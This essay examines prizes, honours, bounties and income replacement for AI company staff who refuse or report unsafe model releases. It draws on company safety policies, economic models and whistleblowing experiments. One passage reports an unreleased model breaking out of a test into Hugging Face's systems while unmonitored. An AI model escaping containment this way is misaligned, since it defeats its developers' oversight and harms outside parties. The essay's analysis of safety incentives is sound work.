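# Rewarding Refusal: Prizes, Recognition and Honours for People Who Stop Unsafe AI Deployments

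## The decision to refuse, and the ways it might be rewarded

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangers before release, and their own staff are usually the first to learn that a test went badly or never took place. An employee who then refuses to help with the release, or who takes the concern to someone with the power to stop it, may prevent serious harm. They also risk losing their job, a large sum of money and the goodwill of colleagues. Prizes, public recognition and professional honours are one possible way to encourage such acts. Other fields have long honoured inventors, whistleblowers and people who averted disasters, and most of the available evidence on such awards comes from those fields.

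In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a large AI company is finishing the paperwork on a Thursday for a model due out on Monday. Company rules require a test of whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. She finds in the logs that the team ran the test only on an earlier version, and that the model has since had weeks of further training. The summary for the executives lists the test as passed. She does not know whether the final version is dangerous, because nobody has tested it.

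### What she can do, and what it costs

If she says nothing, she will notice no immediate loss. Her salary continues and her stock keeps vesting, meaning she gains ownership of it in instalments for as long as she stays at the company. If the model proves harmless, nobody will ask about the logs. But she may feel guilty, and her reputation may suffer if an accident later leads investigators to examine them.

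She can object by telling her manager or the colleague who ran the test that the result does not cover the final version. That means an awkward conversation and some irritation from people who have worked nights to meet the date. Most people seem to begin this way. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, then try an official channel, and approach the press last. In the cases collected by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, most people also spoke up internally first and went outside after that failed.

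If her manager dismisses her safety concern, she can escalate it by taking it to someone with more authority inside the organisation. A formal report of this kind is also internal whistleblowing. Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, either inside the organisation (internal) or outside it (external). Her manager may find out that she went over his head, and she may lose friends on the team if the launch is delayed. She may also face retaliation, which is punishment for objecting or reporting, such as dismissal, demotion or harassment. Anonymous surveys indicate that AI employees fear retaliation, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*.

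How much a formal channel protects her depends on its design. When Transformer examined OpenAI's channel in late 2025, reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows anonymous reports and gives staff a choice of recipients, but anonymity offers little protection when only five people could have read the logs. She may still be protected if she is unsure about the danger. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, four said they protect people who report in good faith, without requiring certainty that a violation occurred.

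Refusal means declining to do or approve work on a release that one judges unsafe, either while staying in the organisation or by resigning. An OpenAI employee who stays but will not sign the paperwork for a release risks losing both job and stock. Most staff there work "at will", as Transformer notes, so the company can dismiss them without showing cause, and a dismissed employee can lose future stock payouts. Stock pay at OpenAI averages $1.5 million per employee across a staff of about 4,000, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, which draws on figures the company showed investors. A few very large grants may pull that average up, but even a fraction of it would make most people hesitate. The refusal may also change nothing, because a colleague can quickly finish the paperwork.

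If she resigns, she will lose unvested stock that she might otherwise have kept, along with her access to the logs and her seat in the meeting. She could also lose stock she already owns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how one OpenAI researcher put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by declining to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Anthropic now pledges not to use such agreements in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

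The last option is external whistleblowing, to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. It would probably hurt her job prospects the most, since few companies build models of this kind and their managers know one another. The law protects her only in part. A section of the California Labor Code cited by LawAI, a legal research institute, protects employees who report violations of law to a government agency or inside the company. Skipping a test may or may not break a law, and running one that she considers too easy almost certainly doesn't. Sayidali and colleagues write that California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects warnings about danger, as opposed to lawbreaking, only where the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. She would have to judge whether the model's risk is that high without the one test that could show it. A bill before the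 US Senate would lower the threshold to a "substantial and specific" danger.

### How a large AI company decides on a release

Whether any of this can stop Monday's launch depends on who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies whose safety policies have provisions on accountability. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, as is usual, specialists assess the risk and one or two executives decide.

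OpenAI staff test new models for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They send their reports to an internal Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend release, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision, which the board can reverse. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adds that the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and refers to the earlier document for how the company governs deployment.

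These arrangements are changing. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), nobody disputes that separate leaders now handle biological and cyber risk. An engineer there who is worried about biological weapons would do best to find the leader for biological risk.

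Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, decide whether the report is adequate and what it means for deployment, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. The reports come out every three to six months, not with each release, but a significantly more capable model triggers its own analysis.

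An ordinary engineer has no veto in either company. The chief executive, the board and Anthropic's scaling officer can formally hold up a release, and an advisory group can do so in practice by asking for more tests. Staff who run the tests and write the reports can slow a release informally, because the decision-makers need their work. Her best chance on that Thursday is therefore to tell one of those decision-makers about the missing test before Monday. Such findings do sometimes slow a company down. OpenAI paused work on its Astra model in August 2026 when it suspected that the model had reached the framework's highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed that level and said it required stronger safeguards.

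It helps her if she can point to a broken rule, but such rules have become less mechanical, at least at Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. The February 2026 version changed that approach. The current text asks for strong arguments that a model is safe and leaves more to judgement. Anthropic's reporting channel covers potential noncompliance with the policy, so it is poorly suited to an engineer who thinks the executives followed every step and still reached the wrong answer. Anyone designing a reward has to decide whether that engineer deserves it too.

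### Five kinds of reward

The rewards differ in who pays, at what moment, and for what.

| Reward | Who pays | When | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition award | Usually a foundation, university or professional society | After the act, sometimes decades after | Conduct that the judges admire; its main value is public esteem, with or without money |
| Inducement prize | A sponsor who announces the terms in advance | When someone reaches the stated goal | The result |
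| Bounty | Usually a government agency | After a report succeeds | The report; the sum is often a share of the fine it leads to |
| Income replacement | A charity, a legal fund or a government scheme | After the loss, or as a promise beforehand | Part of what the person lost by refusing or speaking up |
| Promotion or bonus | The employer | At the next pay review, or at once | Conduct that managers value |

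A recognition award is the most natural fit for the engineer's act, because judges can look at everything she knew and did. One example is the Future of Life Award, for people who helped avert disasters, and there is also a proposal for an AI integrity prize. The weakness of these awards is that they can arrive years later, so they can affect her choice on Thursday only if she already knows they exist and thinks she might receive one.

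Inducement prizes and bounties promise a definite reward in advance, and both fit her case badly. A sponsor can offer a prize for finding a flaw in a model, but a prize for stopping a release would also pay people to stop safe releases. A bounty paid as a share of a fine requires an authority to fine the company for a violation, and if she persuades the company to run the test, there will be no fine to share.

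Income replacement gives her no new reason to refuse, but it removes part of her reason to keep quiet. A $50,000 award would cover about a thirtieth of the average OpenAI stock figure, so its effect would have to come mostly from the honour. A fund meant to compensate her fully would need to be far larger.

Of those who could reward an employee for stopping a deployment, only her employer can see the logs. It could reward her within days without publishing anything confidential, but the executive who approves her bonus may be the one whose launch she delayed.

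### A success that leaves nothing to see

Suppose she escalates and the company postpones the release to run the test. If the model fails, the company has had a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or intervention. A few people inside will know what she did, though the company may have good reasons to keep the details secret. If the model passes, she has delayed everyone by a week for no apparent benefit. Her decision was equally sound in both cases, since she knew the same facts on Thursday. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what was known at the time, would lead a prize jury to honour her only if the model failed.

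If the executives ignore her and people die, her warning becomes famous. A reward that requires proof of harm will therefore tend to go to people who tried and failed to stop a release, and to miss those who succeeded.

The breach that prompted OpenAI's rewrite illustrates the problem. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that monitoring was not running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% extra computing. If an employee had insisted on such monitoring beforehand and it had worked, the company would have had a large bill and no breach to justify it.

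### How far the evidence stands from the case

No trial has tested any of these rewards on AI staff. The closest research on these staff consists of surveys, such as one in which AIWI invited employees of six leading AI companies to answer anonymously about raising concerns. Such surveys can measure employees' fear but not the effect of a prize.

Economic theory can model the engineer's exact situation, but its predictions depend on what it assumes about her motives. One such motive is image motivation, the wish to be seen by others, or by oneself, as a good person. An honour appeals directly to that wish. Theorists also worry about crowding out, in which offering a reward reduces moral or intrinsic motivation. If she could earn money by refusing, she might feel less sure of her own reasons or expect colleagues to doubt them.

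Experiments on paying and praising people who report wrongdoing are closer to the decision to refuse an AI deployment than most other research. But they mostly concern misconduct that has already happened and that everyone would recognise, such as fraud, while a person who refuses a deployment would be reporting a danger that may not exist. Trials of workplace awards and histories of prizes for inventions offer firmer measurements because someone could count the work or inspect the machine, but a refusal produces nothing to count.

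Psychologists study moral courage, which is acting on a moral conviction despite expecting to suffer for it, and how onlookers judge people who show it. Much of this work asks people what they would do, and it is easier to say you would act bravely than to do it when you could lose unvested stock. Honours for individuals who prevented disasters reward an act similar to refusing an unsafe deployment, but there have been few of them, and many came too late to have influenced the person they honoured. Organisations that reward dissent or the reporting of errors have bosses and deadlines, as an AI company does, but many also have outside regulators and professional habits that took decades to form.

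The record from inside AI companies covers the relevant people and decisions, but it is small and contested. AIWI has gathered six named cases and sixteen anonymous accounts from AI and large technology companies, all from people who spoke, so those who kept silent are missing. Outsiders often cannot settle even the basic facts. When OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, the employees said the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

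## What theory predicts about rewarding refusal

Economists would treat the engineer's decision as a comparison between what she expects to gain by refusing and what she expects to lose. She refuses when

moral satisfaction + expected esteem + expected reward > expected loss

Each term is the difference between refusing and keeping quiet, measured in dollars so that the terms can be added. Moral satisfaction is what acting on her conviction is worth to her, including the guilt she avoids. Expected esteem is the value she places on other people's good opinion, multiplied by the chance that they learn what she did. It can be negative, since teammates who lost their launch date may think less of her. Expected reward is any money or advancement multiplied by the chance of getting it. Expected loss is the stock, pay and future work she puts at risk, multiplied by the chance of losing them.

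| Reward | Term it mainly changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition award | Expected esteem | More people hear of the act, and respected judges vouch for it; prize money adds a little to expected reward |
| Inducement prize | Expected reward | It pays if she reaches the stated goal |
| Bounty | Expected reward | The sum may be large, but the chance of getting it is often small |
| Income replacement | Expected loss | It covers part of what she gives up |
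| Promotion or bonus | Expected reward and expected loss | It pays her, and it shows her that objecting has not ended her career there |

None of these rewards aims at moral satisfaction, though a reward may reduce it through crowding out.

Real cases give a rough idea of how the terms compare. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers in many industries. Employers retaliated in 57–67% of the cases, and careers suffered in 43–57%, with the ranges allowing for cases where the facts are unclear. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have had a moral motive, while financial incentives played a part in 27% of the cases. The cases show that moral satisfaction can outweigh a serious loss for some people, but the lists include only people who spoke up, mostly famous ones, and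 so leave out everyone for whom it did not.

### What a prize is worth in dollars

Suppose a foundation gives $100,000 a year to one person who refused to help with an unsafe AI release, and 20 people are eligible each year. If all have the same chance of winning, the prize has an expected value of $5,000 for each. For an employee who would lose a $2 million equity stake, roughly the sum one OpenAI researcher put at risk in 2024, that is 0.25% of the loss. A fund that replaced half of the loss would be worth $1 million to her, 200 times the expected value of the prize. The foundation would have to raise its prize to $20 million a year to match that.

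The comparison changes little if she is unsure of losing the stock. At a 50% chance, her expected loss is $1 million, and replacing half of that is worth $500,000, still 100 times what the prize is worth to her. Having fewer rivals for the prize would make more difference. If she were the only eligible person and sure to win, the prize would cover 5% of the stake.

As a sum of money, the prize could sway only someone who was already very close to refusing. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) has a stricter result. In its model, when an employer can retaliate, nobody reports unless the reward reaches a certain minimum. Real employees differ in conscience and savings, so the cut-off would be less sharp, but a reward far below what they would lose should still persuade few of them.

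### What an honour adds

Unlike $5,000, an honour can bring her esteem from people who would otherwise never have heard of her, and give colleagues who were unsure about her a reason to think she acted well. The foundation could also honour all 20 people in the same year at little extra cost, although each honour might then count for less.

An award might also help the recipient find work, but theory is divided on this. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, model an employer who decides whether to hire someone before deciding whether to break the law. An employer with enough to gain from a crime hires a worker only if the profit the worker adds exceeds the punishment multiplied by the chance that the worker will report the crime. Suppose the worker would add $300,000 in profit and the punishment is $5 million. If the employer puts the chance of a report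 at 4%, the expected punishment is $200,000 and the worker gets the job. If an award for integrity leads the employer to put the chance at 10%, the expected punishment rises to $500,000 and the employer doesn't hire the worker.

An employer with nothing to gain from breaking the law would hire her in either case, and one that wanted to look careful might even prefer her. So an honour would hurt her prospects most at the companies with the most to hide. De Mot and Mungan acknowledge that direct evidence of such hiring is hard to find, because managers have good reason to conceal it.

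The remaining benefit goes mostly to people who never win. An award publicly shows what a profession admires, and an engineer who hears about it may expect more support from her colleagues if she objects. That expectation could matter more than the effect on the winner, who has already acted.

### How a reward can blur the signal

How much onlookers esteem a person depends on what they think her reasons were, and a reward can change what they think. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models this. Everyone in the model has some degree of moral concern and some degree of greed, which nobody else can observe. Onlookers see only what a person does and what reward was on offer. People want others to think them caring and not greedy, which is the image motivation described earlier. Each person therefore weighs the moral value of a good deed, the reward, the effort, and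 the effect on their image.

Without a reward, a costly good deed is strong evidence of moral concern. Once there is a reward, the same deed may come from someone who wants the money, so onlookers give less moral credit for it. If moral concern and greed are unrelated and each follows a bell curve, the share of an unusually generous act that onlookers put down to moral concern is

credit = 1 ÷ (1 + θ²y²)

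where y is the size of the reward and θ is how much people vary in greed compared with how much they vary in moral concern. Suppose they vary equally in both, so that θ is 1. With no reward, onlookers credit the whole of it to moral concern. With a reward of one unit they credit half, and with two units a fifth.

The loss of credit can outweigh the attraction of the reward. In one case that Bénabou and Tirole plot, people care a great deal about seeming kind and not at all about seeming greedy. With the model's cost parameter set to 1, the average contribution is 4 + y + 14.6 ÷ (1 + 0.04y²), where y is the reward and the last term is what people contribute for the sake of their image. With no reward, the average is 18.6. A reward of 5 reduces it to 16.3, and it takes a reward of almost 13 to bring it back to 18.6. If people cared nothing for their image, the last term would vanish and the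 same reward of 5 would raise the average from 4 to 9.

In this model, the reward crowds out esteem from others but leaves moral concern unchanged. Bénabou and Tirole point out that the same mathematics also applies to self-respect, because people remember what they did better than why they did it. An engineer who accepted a large sum for refusing might later wonder whether she had acted on principle or for the money. If she foresaw that doubt when deciding, refusing would give her less moral satisfaction.

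Probably little of this would apply to a modest prize. Bénabou and Tirole show that a particularly sharp drop can occur around the point where a good deed stops being a sacrifice and becomes profitable. An engineer who gives up $2 million and wins $100,000 is still $1.9 million poorer, so nobody could sensibly think she did it for the prize. Even a prize that replaced half of her loss would leave her $1 million worse off, and her refusal would still look like a sacrifice. With a $3 million bounty, she would come out ahead, and people would suspect that she refused for the money.

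Publicity can also make the signal less clear, since some people crave attention more than others. The more famous an award makes its winners, the more onlookers will suspect that someone refused in order to win it. In the model, when publicity is already high, its benefit grows only with the cube root of publicity, so a sponsor would need eight times the publicity to double the benefit. Winners cannot always remove the doubt by giving the money away, because onlookers may take that for vanity too.

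Bénabou and Tirole are nonetheless fairly encouraging about honours for acts like hers. They distinguish deeds that people do mainly to gain distinction from those they do mainly to avoid shame. Few people are willing to make a great sacrifice and few get the opportunity, so a heroic act brings much honour and not doing one brings little disgrace. They conclude that esteem can adequately replace material rewards for self-sacrifice, heroism and great inventions. But as refusals become common, each one earns less honour, which weakens the effect of any further incentive.

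If refusing became normal, shame could become the main motive for it. In a profession where almost everyone refuses to sign off when a test is missing, the few who sign stand out, and each new refusal adds to the pressure on them. This pressure is harder to create where outsiders cannot tell who had the chance to object. An engineer who stayed silent can escape most of the blame by saying she never saw the logs.

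### Paying for reports, and paying for false ones

Bounties have a separate theory, mostly about deterrence. In Givati's *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), an employer decides whether to break the law, and an employee decides whether to report it. An employee who reports loses something, such as friends or future jobs. The employee can also make a false report, which sometimes succeeds. The government must choose the reward that does the most good after allowing for these losses and for false reports.

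In Givati's model, the best reward at first rises as false reports become more likely to succeed. Suppose the fine is $10 million, a guilty employer pays it 60% of the time, and false reports cause an innocent employer to pay it 10% of the time. Obeying the law then saves the employer 50% of the fine, or $5 million. If innocent employers pay 30% of the time instead, obeying the law saves only $3 million, and more employers will break it. A larger reward widens the gap again by making true reports more common. Eventually, though, the reward needed would attract so many false reports that the government does better to offer no reward.

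Similarly, the more an employee stands to lose by reporting, the larger the reward should be, up to the point where reporting does employees so much harm that no reward is worth offering. *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017) gives the example of young employees at a start-up, who may need a larger reward than car workers close to retirement because they have more future work to lose. AI staff with large stock grants are an extreme case. On this reasoning, they should be offered either much more than a $100,000 prize or nothing.

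But the theory fits the engineer's case only loosely. A bounty deters an employer by making a fine more likely, whereas her refusal directly delays the release. Givati also assumes the government knows what the employer gains from a violation. De Mot and Mungan drop that assumption and find that the best reward then tends to rise with the harm, which would favour larger rewards for reports about catastrophic risks.

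Large outside rewards may also make it harder to fix problems inside the company, where the engineer has her best chance of stopping a launch. In Iwasaki's model (*Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, 2018), raising the reward for external reports at first makes internal reports more likely, then less likely, until they disappear. Internal reports can prevent harm, whereas external ones mainly deter future violations, so the best reward balances the two. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes another side effect, modelled by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng. If rewards are very high, managers who discover a safety flaw stop telling the employees who could repair it, for fear that those employees will report it instead. At an AI company, managers might let fewer people open the test logs. An award open to people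 who objected internally would avoid the problem Iwasaki describes, but managers who feared publicity could still restrict access.

### Rewarding one task among several

Besides deciding whether to object, the engineer writes code, runs tests, repairs faults and helps the team meet its deadlines. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. In their leading example, a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, so teachers spend more time on the basic skills that the tests cover and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

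In the simplest case, effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on another, so a worker will do both only if an extra hour on each pays the same. If the employer cannot measure the second task, an extra hour on it pays nothing. An employer who wants both done must therefore offer a fixed wage, with no bonus for the first task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly without a bonus, so the worker still does both tasks for a fixed wage.

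If a company paid a bonus for each safety objection, which is easy to count, staff might neglect careful testing and quiet repairs, which are hard to measure. They might also save up faults to object to later. An occasional award for a person's whole conduct is less likely to have these effects, partly because nobody can earn it by producing objections in bulk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other suggestion may be more useful to an AI company. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by cutting the rewards for whatever competes with it. If the engineer's bonus depends on launching by Monday, the company is paying her to overlook the missing test, and dropping the bonus would lower the expected loss on the right-hand side of her inequality. The company could also separate the jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is best to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with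 strong incentives, and another worker the rest, with weak ones. Safety testers would then have no bonus that depends on the launch date, though they might still own stock that gains from the launch.

### When most objections are false alarms

The design of an award also has to allow for employees who are wrong. In an invented example, companies plan 1,000 releases, of which 20 are dangerous. Staff are good at spotting danger, objecting to 80% of the dangerous releases and only 5% of the safe ones.

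| | Staff object | Nobody objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous release | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe release | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

If companies act on all 65 objections, 16 prevent harm and 49 delay a safe product. Needless delays outnumber prevented harms because safe releases are much more common than dangerous ones, and the imbalance is little evidence of poor judgement by employees. The objections are still worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about three times as much harm as a needless delay. Releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would easily meet that threshold.

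A reward makes the calculation harder because it should be judged by the objections it adds. Suppose a prize makes staff readier to object, so that they catch 18 of the dangerous releases, two more than before, and object to 98 safe ones, 49 more than before. The prize is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does at least about 25 times as much harm as a needless delay. That may well be true for catastrophic risks, but a prize that looks excellent when averaged over all objections can look much weaker when only the added ones are counted.

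A jury that wants to honour people for "harm prevented" would have to pick the 16 out of the 65. It would have no accidents to go by, because the companies withdrew or changed all 65 releases before they caused harm. For each release, the jury would need to know that the original version was dangerous and that the company would have released it if nobody had objected. Further tests might settle whether it was dangerous, but the company will often say, sometimes correctly, that it would have caught the problem anyway.

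A jury has much less to establish if the prize is for a well-founded objection. It needs to find out what the employee knew, whether that justified her worry, whether she made reasonable checks, and whether she told someone who could act. An objection about the missing test would qualify whether the model later passed or failed. Some of the 49 false alarms would deserve the honour as much as the 16 true ones. An objection based on a rumour would not deserve it, even if the model turned out to be dangerous. The jury would still need the logs or a witness who had read them, and a company may refuse to provide either.

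The standard of evidence matters too. In the model of Buccirossi and colleagues, a court that demands too much proof discourages every report, while one that demands too little encourages employees to report whether or not the company is guilty, so the company gains nothing by behaving well. A jury for an AI award could make either mistake, by insisting on proof that a disaster was averted or by honouring anyone who expressed concern. Buccirossi and colleagues would also punish people who knowingly lie to collect a reward. A jury has no such power, but it could publicly withdraw the honour.

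### The size and sign of crowding out

These models show when a reward could backfire, but not how often those conditions hold among AI engineers. That depends largely on how much engineers care about their image, how their colleagues would view a prize, and whether they see refusing as a moral act or as part of the job. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, used an experiment to test whether payment turns whistleblowers in the public's eyes "from heroes to greedy snitches". *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* reports that rewards had a weaker discouraging effect on people who care about others than on the self-interested. If that holds for AI staff, rewards are least likely to discourage the people who are most likely to refuse.

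Whether a reward weakens or strengthens moral satisfaction and esteem matters most when the reward is small. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million by refusing, and the moral satisfaction and esteem she would gain are worth just under that to her. A prize worth $5,000 in expectation would be enough to make her refuse. But if the prize reduced her moral satisfaction and esteem by 0.25%, the benefit would be gone, and any larger reduction would make her less likely to refuse than before. An honour that raised them by 1% would be worth $20,000 to her, four times the expected value of the prize. If a fund replaced half of her loss, crowding out would have to halve her moral satisfaction and esteem to cancel the gain.

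## Paying and praising people who report wrongdoing

In theory, a reward could make people more willing or less willing to report wrongdoing, and several economists have run experiments to find out which. The experiment by Butler and colleagues is the most useful for judging an award because it tested money and public judgement together.

### Money and public judgement in a laboratory firm

The 471 participants came to a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each session, six formed "the public" and the rest worked in firms of three. The members of each firm first did tasks with shared earnings, such as guessing whether Klee or Kandinsky had painted a picture, to build some loyalty to one another. One of them then became the manager. The two employees solved sums to earn money for themselves and for a common fund, which the firm later divided among its members. The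 manager could double the fund by solving harder sums or by "breaking the law", which took 2 units of experimental money, worth a dollar, from each member of the public.

Each employee had to say in advance whether they would report the manager for breaking the law. Reporting cost the employee 5 units and the manager 14, and returned nothing to the public. The employees gained from the crime through the common fund, much as an AI engineer who owns company stock gains from a launch.

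Butler and colleagues varied three things between sessions. In some sessions, an employee who reported received a reward of 10 units, for a net gain of 5 units. In some, members of the public could send that employee a smiling, neutral or frowning face, and employees knew this before they decided. In some, members of the public knew that they lost money when a manager broke the law, while in others they knew only that managers could break the law. The share of employees willing to report was as follows.

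| | Public unaware of its loss | Public aware of its loss |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, no faces | 19% | 23% |
| No reward, faces | 9% | 18% |
| Reward, no faces | 59% | 21% |
| Reward, faces | 40% | 57% |

The reward increased reporting roughly threefold or more in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, where the public knew of its loss but could not respond, the reward made no difference. Butler and colleagues suggest that the money may have displaced a moral motive in that case, but they did not design the experiment to test this, and only 24 employees faced that combination.

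Public judgement had a less consistent effect. When the public knew of its loss and the employee received a reward, the chance of getting a smile or a frown raised reporting from 21% to 57%, a difference that would arise by luck less than one time in a hundred. When the public did not know, judgement lowered reporting from 19% to 9% without a reward (5 of 26 employees against 2 of 22) and from 59% to 40% with one, but neither fall is statistically significant. The effect is clearer when Butler and colleagues analyse all the sessions together. Judgement then lowers reporting by about 16 percentage points when the harm is hidden and raises it by about the same amount when the harm is visible. The evidence that the two settings differ is statistically strong, but the evidence for each effect alone is weaker.

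This matters for AI because a refusal usually concerns a harm that the public cannot see. These results suggest that the engineer who found the missing test might be less willing to object if she expected strangers to judge her. The prospect of public judgement increased reporting only in sessions that also paid a reward. An award that mainly confers esteem is closer to the unpaid sessions, where 7 of 50 employees reported when the public could judge them and 10 of 48 when it could not.

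This is a harsh test of an honour, though, because the faces came from anonymous strangers and could be frowns, while a prize jury offers the winner certain approval from people she may respect. The employees also seem to have misjudged the public. Across all the sessions with faces, 63% of the public sent a smile and only 4% a frown. Unpaid whistleblowers received smiles from 72% of the public when the harm was hidden and from 39% when it was visible, the reverse of what Butler and colleagues had expected. People who knew they had lost money may have blamed everyone in the firm, or used the faces to show their annoyance. Payment did not make the public less approving, so the experiment did not support the fear that a reward turns heroes into "greedy snitches". If AI staff are also too pessimistic about what outsiders would think of them, an award might help by correcting that mistake, even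 for people who never win it.

### Paying people to report their colleagues

Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, studied people who, unlike the students in Santa Barbara, had to keep working with anyone they reported. They were 2,040 employees, mostly teachers, at 151 government schools in Afghanistan. Unannounced visits had found about 18% of staff absent at the average school, and colleagues had to mind the absentees' classes.

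Interviewers phoned the employees, read out the names of ten colleagues, and asked whether each had been at work every day in the previous week. They promised to keep each employee's identity confidential. They offered some employees 100 afghanis (about $1.30, or two hours' pay) for each colleague reported absent, and offered the others nothing. They also told some employees that the names would be used only for research, and others that the names might go to the Ministry of Education, which could cut an absentee's pay or end their contract. The ministry never received any names, and the interviewers told everyone so at the end of the call.

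Payment reduced the share of employees who reported anyone from 15.2% to 10.5% when colleagues might be punished, but raised it from 6.4% to 12.1% when colleagues were safe. Both changes are statistically significant. The small size of the payment cannot fully explain the drop, since the same sum increased reporting when colleagues were safe. Fiorin concludes that people dislike taking money for harming a colleague. In a later survey at the schools, 58% of respondents thought unpaid reporting of absence was right, but 69% had reservations about doing it for pay. Payment reduced reporting only in schools where most of the staff had these reservations.

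Fiorin's explanation differs from Bénabou and Tirole's model, in which people get less credit for a good deed because a reward makes onlookers doubt their motives. In the Afghan schools, reports were confidential, but being paid for them still seemed wrong to many people. How far this would apply to the AI engineer depends on whom her objection hurts. If she reveals that a colleague listed an old test as a pass, he may be disciplined, and a cash prize could look like payment for his disgrace. If she refuses to approve a release because she thinks the required test is too easy, she accuses nobody of misconduct. Her team still misses its launch date, but that is much less harmful than a dismissal.

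Two of Fiorin's other findings may matter more to AI companies than the one about money. Employees offered no payment for reporting wanted their reports to achieve something, and were more than twice as likely to report when the ministry might act on them (15.2% against 6.4%). Despite the promise of confidentiality, 75% of the employees expected trouble if they reported a case, and they were 8.3 percentage points less likely to report than the rest. An AI company could address both problems without a prize by acting visibly on objections and protecting the people who made them.

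Payment did not make the reports less accurate, even though the employees received the money whether or not they told the truth. This makes the false reports Givati describes somewhat less worrying, although $1.30 is a small incentive to lie. Bocconi University's *Never money when you should not reward whistleblowers* highlights a different risk, which Fiorin raises at the end of the study, that having colleagues monitor one another could breed distrust and make the schools work less well.

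### Rewards, fines and plain instructions

An employer can also punish silence or tell staff to speak up. In *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) compared these approaches with rewards, using a game that 505 participants played in groups of five. Everyone started with 100 points. One player could raise his own total and a second player's to 120 each by cutting a third player's to 60. Three players saw what he had done. Any of them could give up 6 points to inform the fifth player, who had seen nothing and could then take points away from the culprit.

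The rules rewarded players for informing, fined them for keeping quiet, only stated that they were obliged to inform, or did none of these. The share of players willing to inform depended heavily on whether they had gained or lost from the switch.

| | Gained | Unaffected | Lost | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 12% | 18% | 71% | 33% |
| Instruction only | 47% | 41% | 76% | 55% |
| Reward of 10 points | 44% | 88% | 100% | 77% |
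| Reward of 50 points | 78% | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| Fine of 10 points | 87% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| Fine of 50 points | 94% | 89% | 100% | 94% |

AI staff who own stock are most like the players who gained. Hardly any of those players informed without an incentive, and they were the only group in which a larger reward worked noticeably better than a small one. Even the small reward exceeded the 6 points that informing cost, and the large one was more than eight times that cost. Butler and colleagues set their reward at twice the cost of reporting, so these experiments tested rewards that made reporting profitable. Someone who gives up $2 million in stock and receives a $100,000 prize still loses $1.9 million, and we can learn little from the laboratory results about rewards that fall so far short of the loss. Fiorin's phone credit may be a closer match, as $1.30 can hardly have made up for the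 trouble that most of the teachers expected.

Fines did slightly better than rewards, but Schmolke and Utikal warn against using fines in practice. In the game, no player who stayed silent could escape the fine. Outside the game, an authority that needs whistleblowers usually doesn't know who else saw the misconduct, so it cannot fine them for staying silent. It can still offer a reward, because employees identify themselves when they come forward to claim it.

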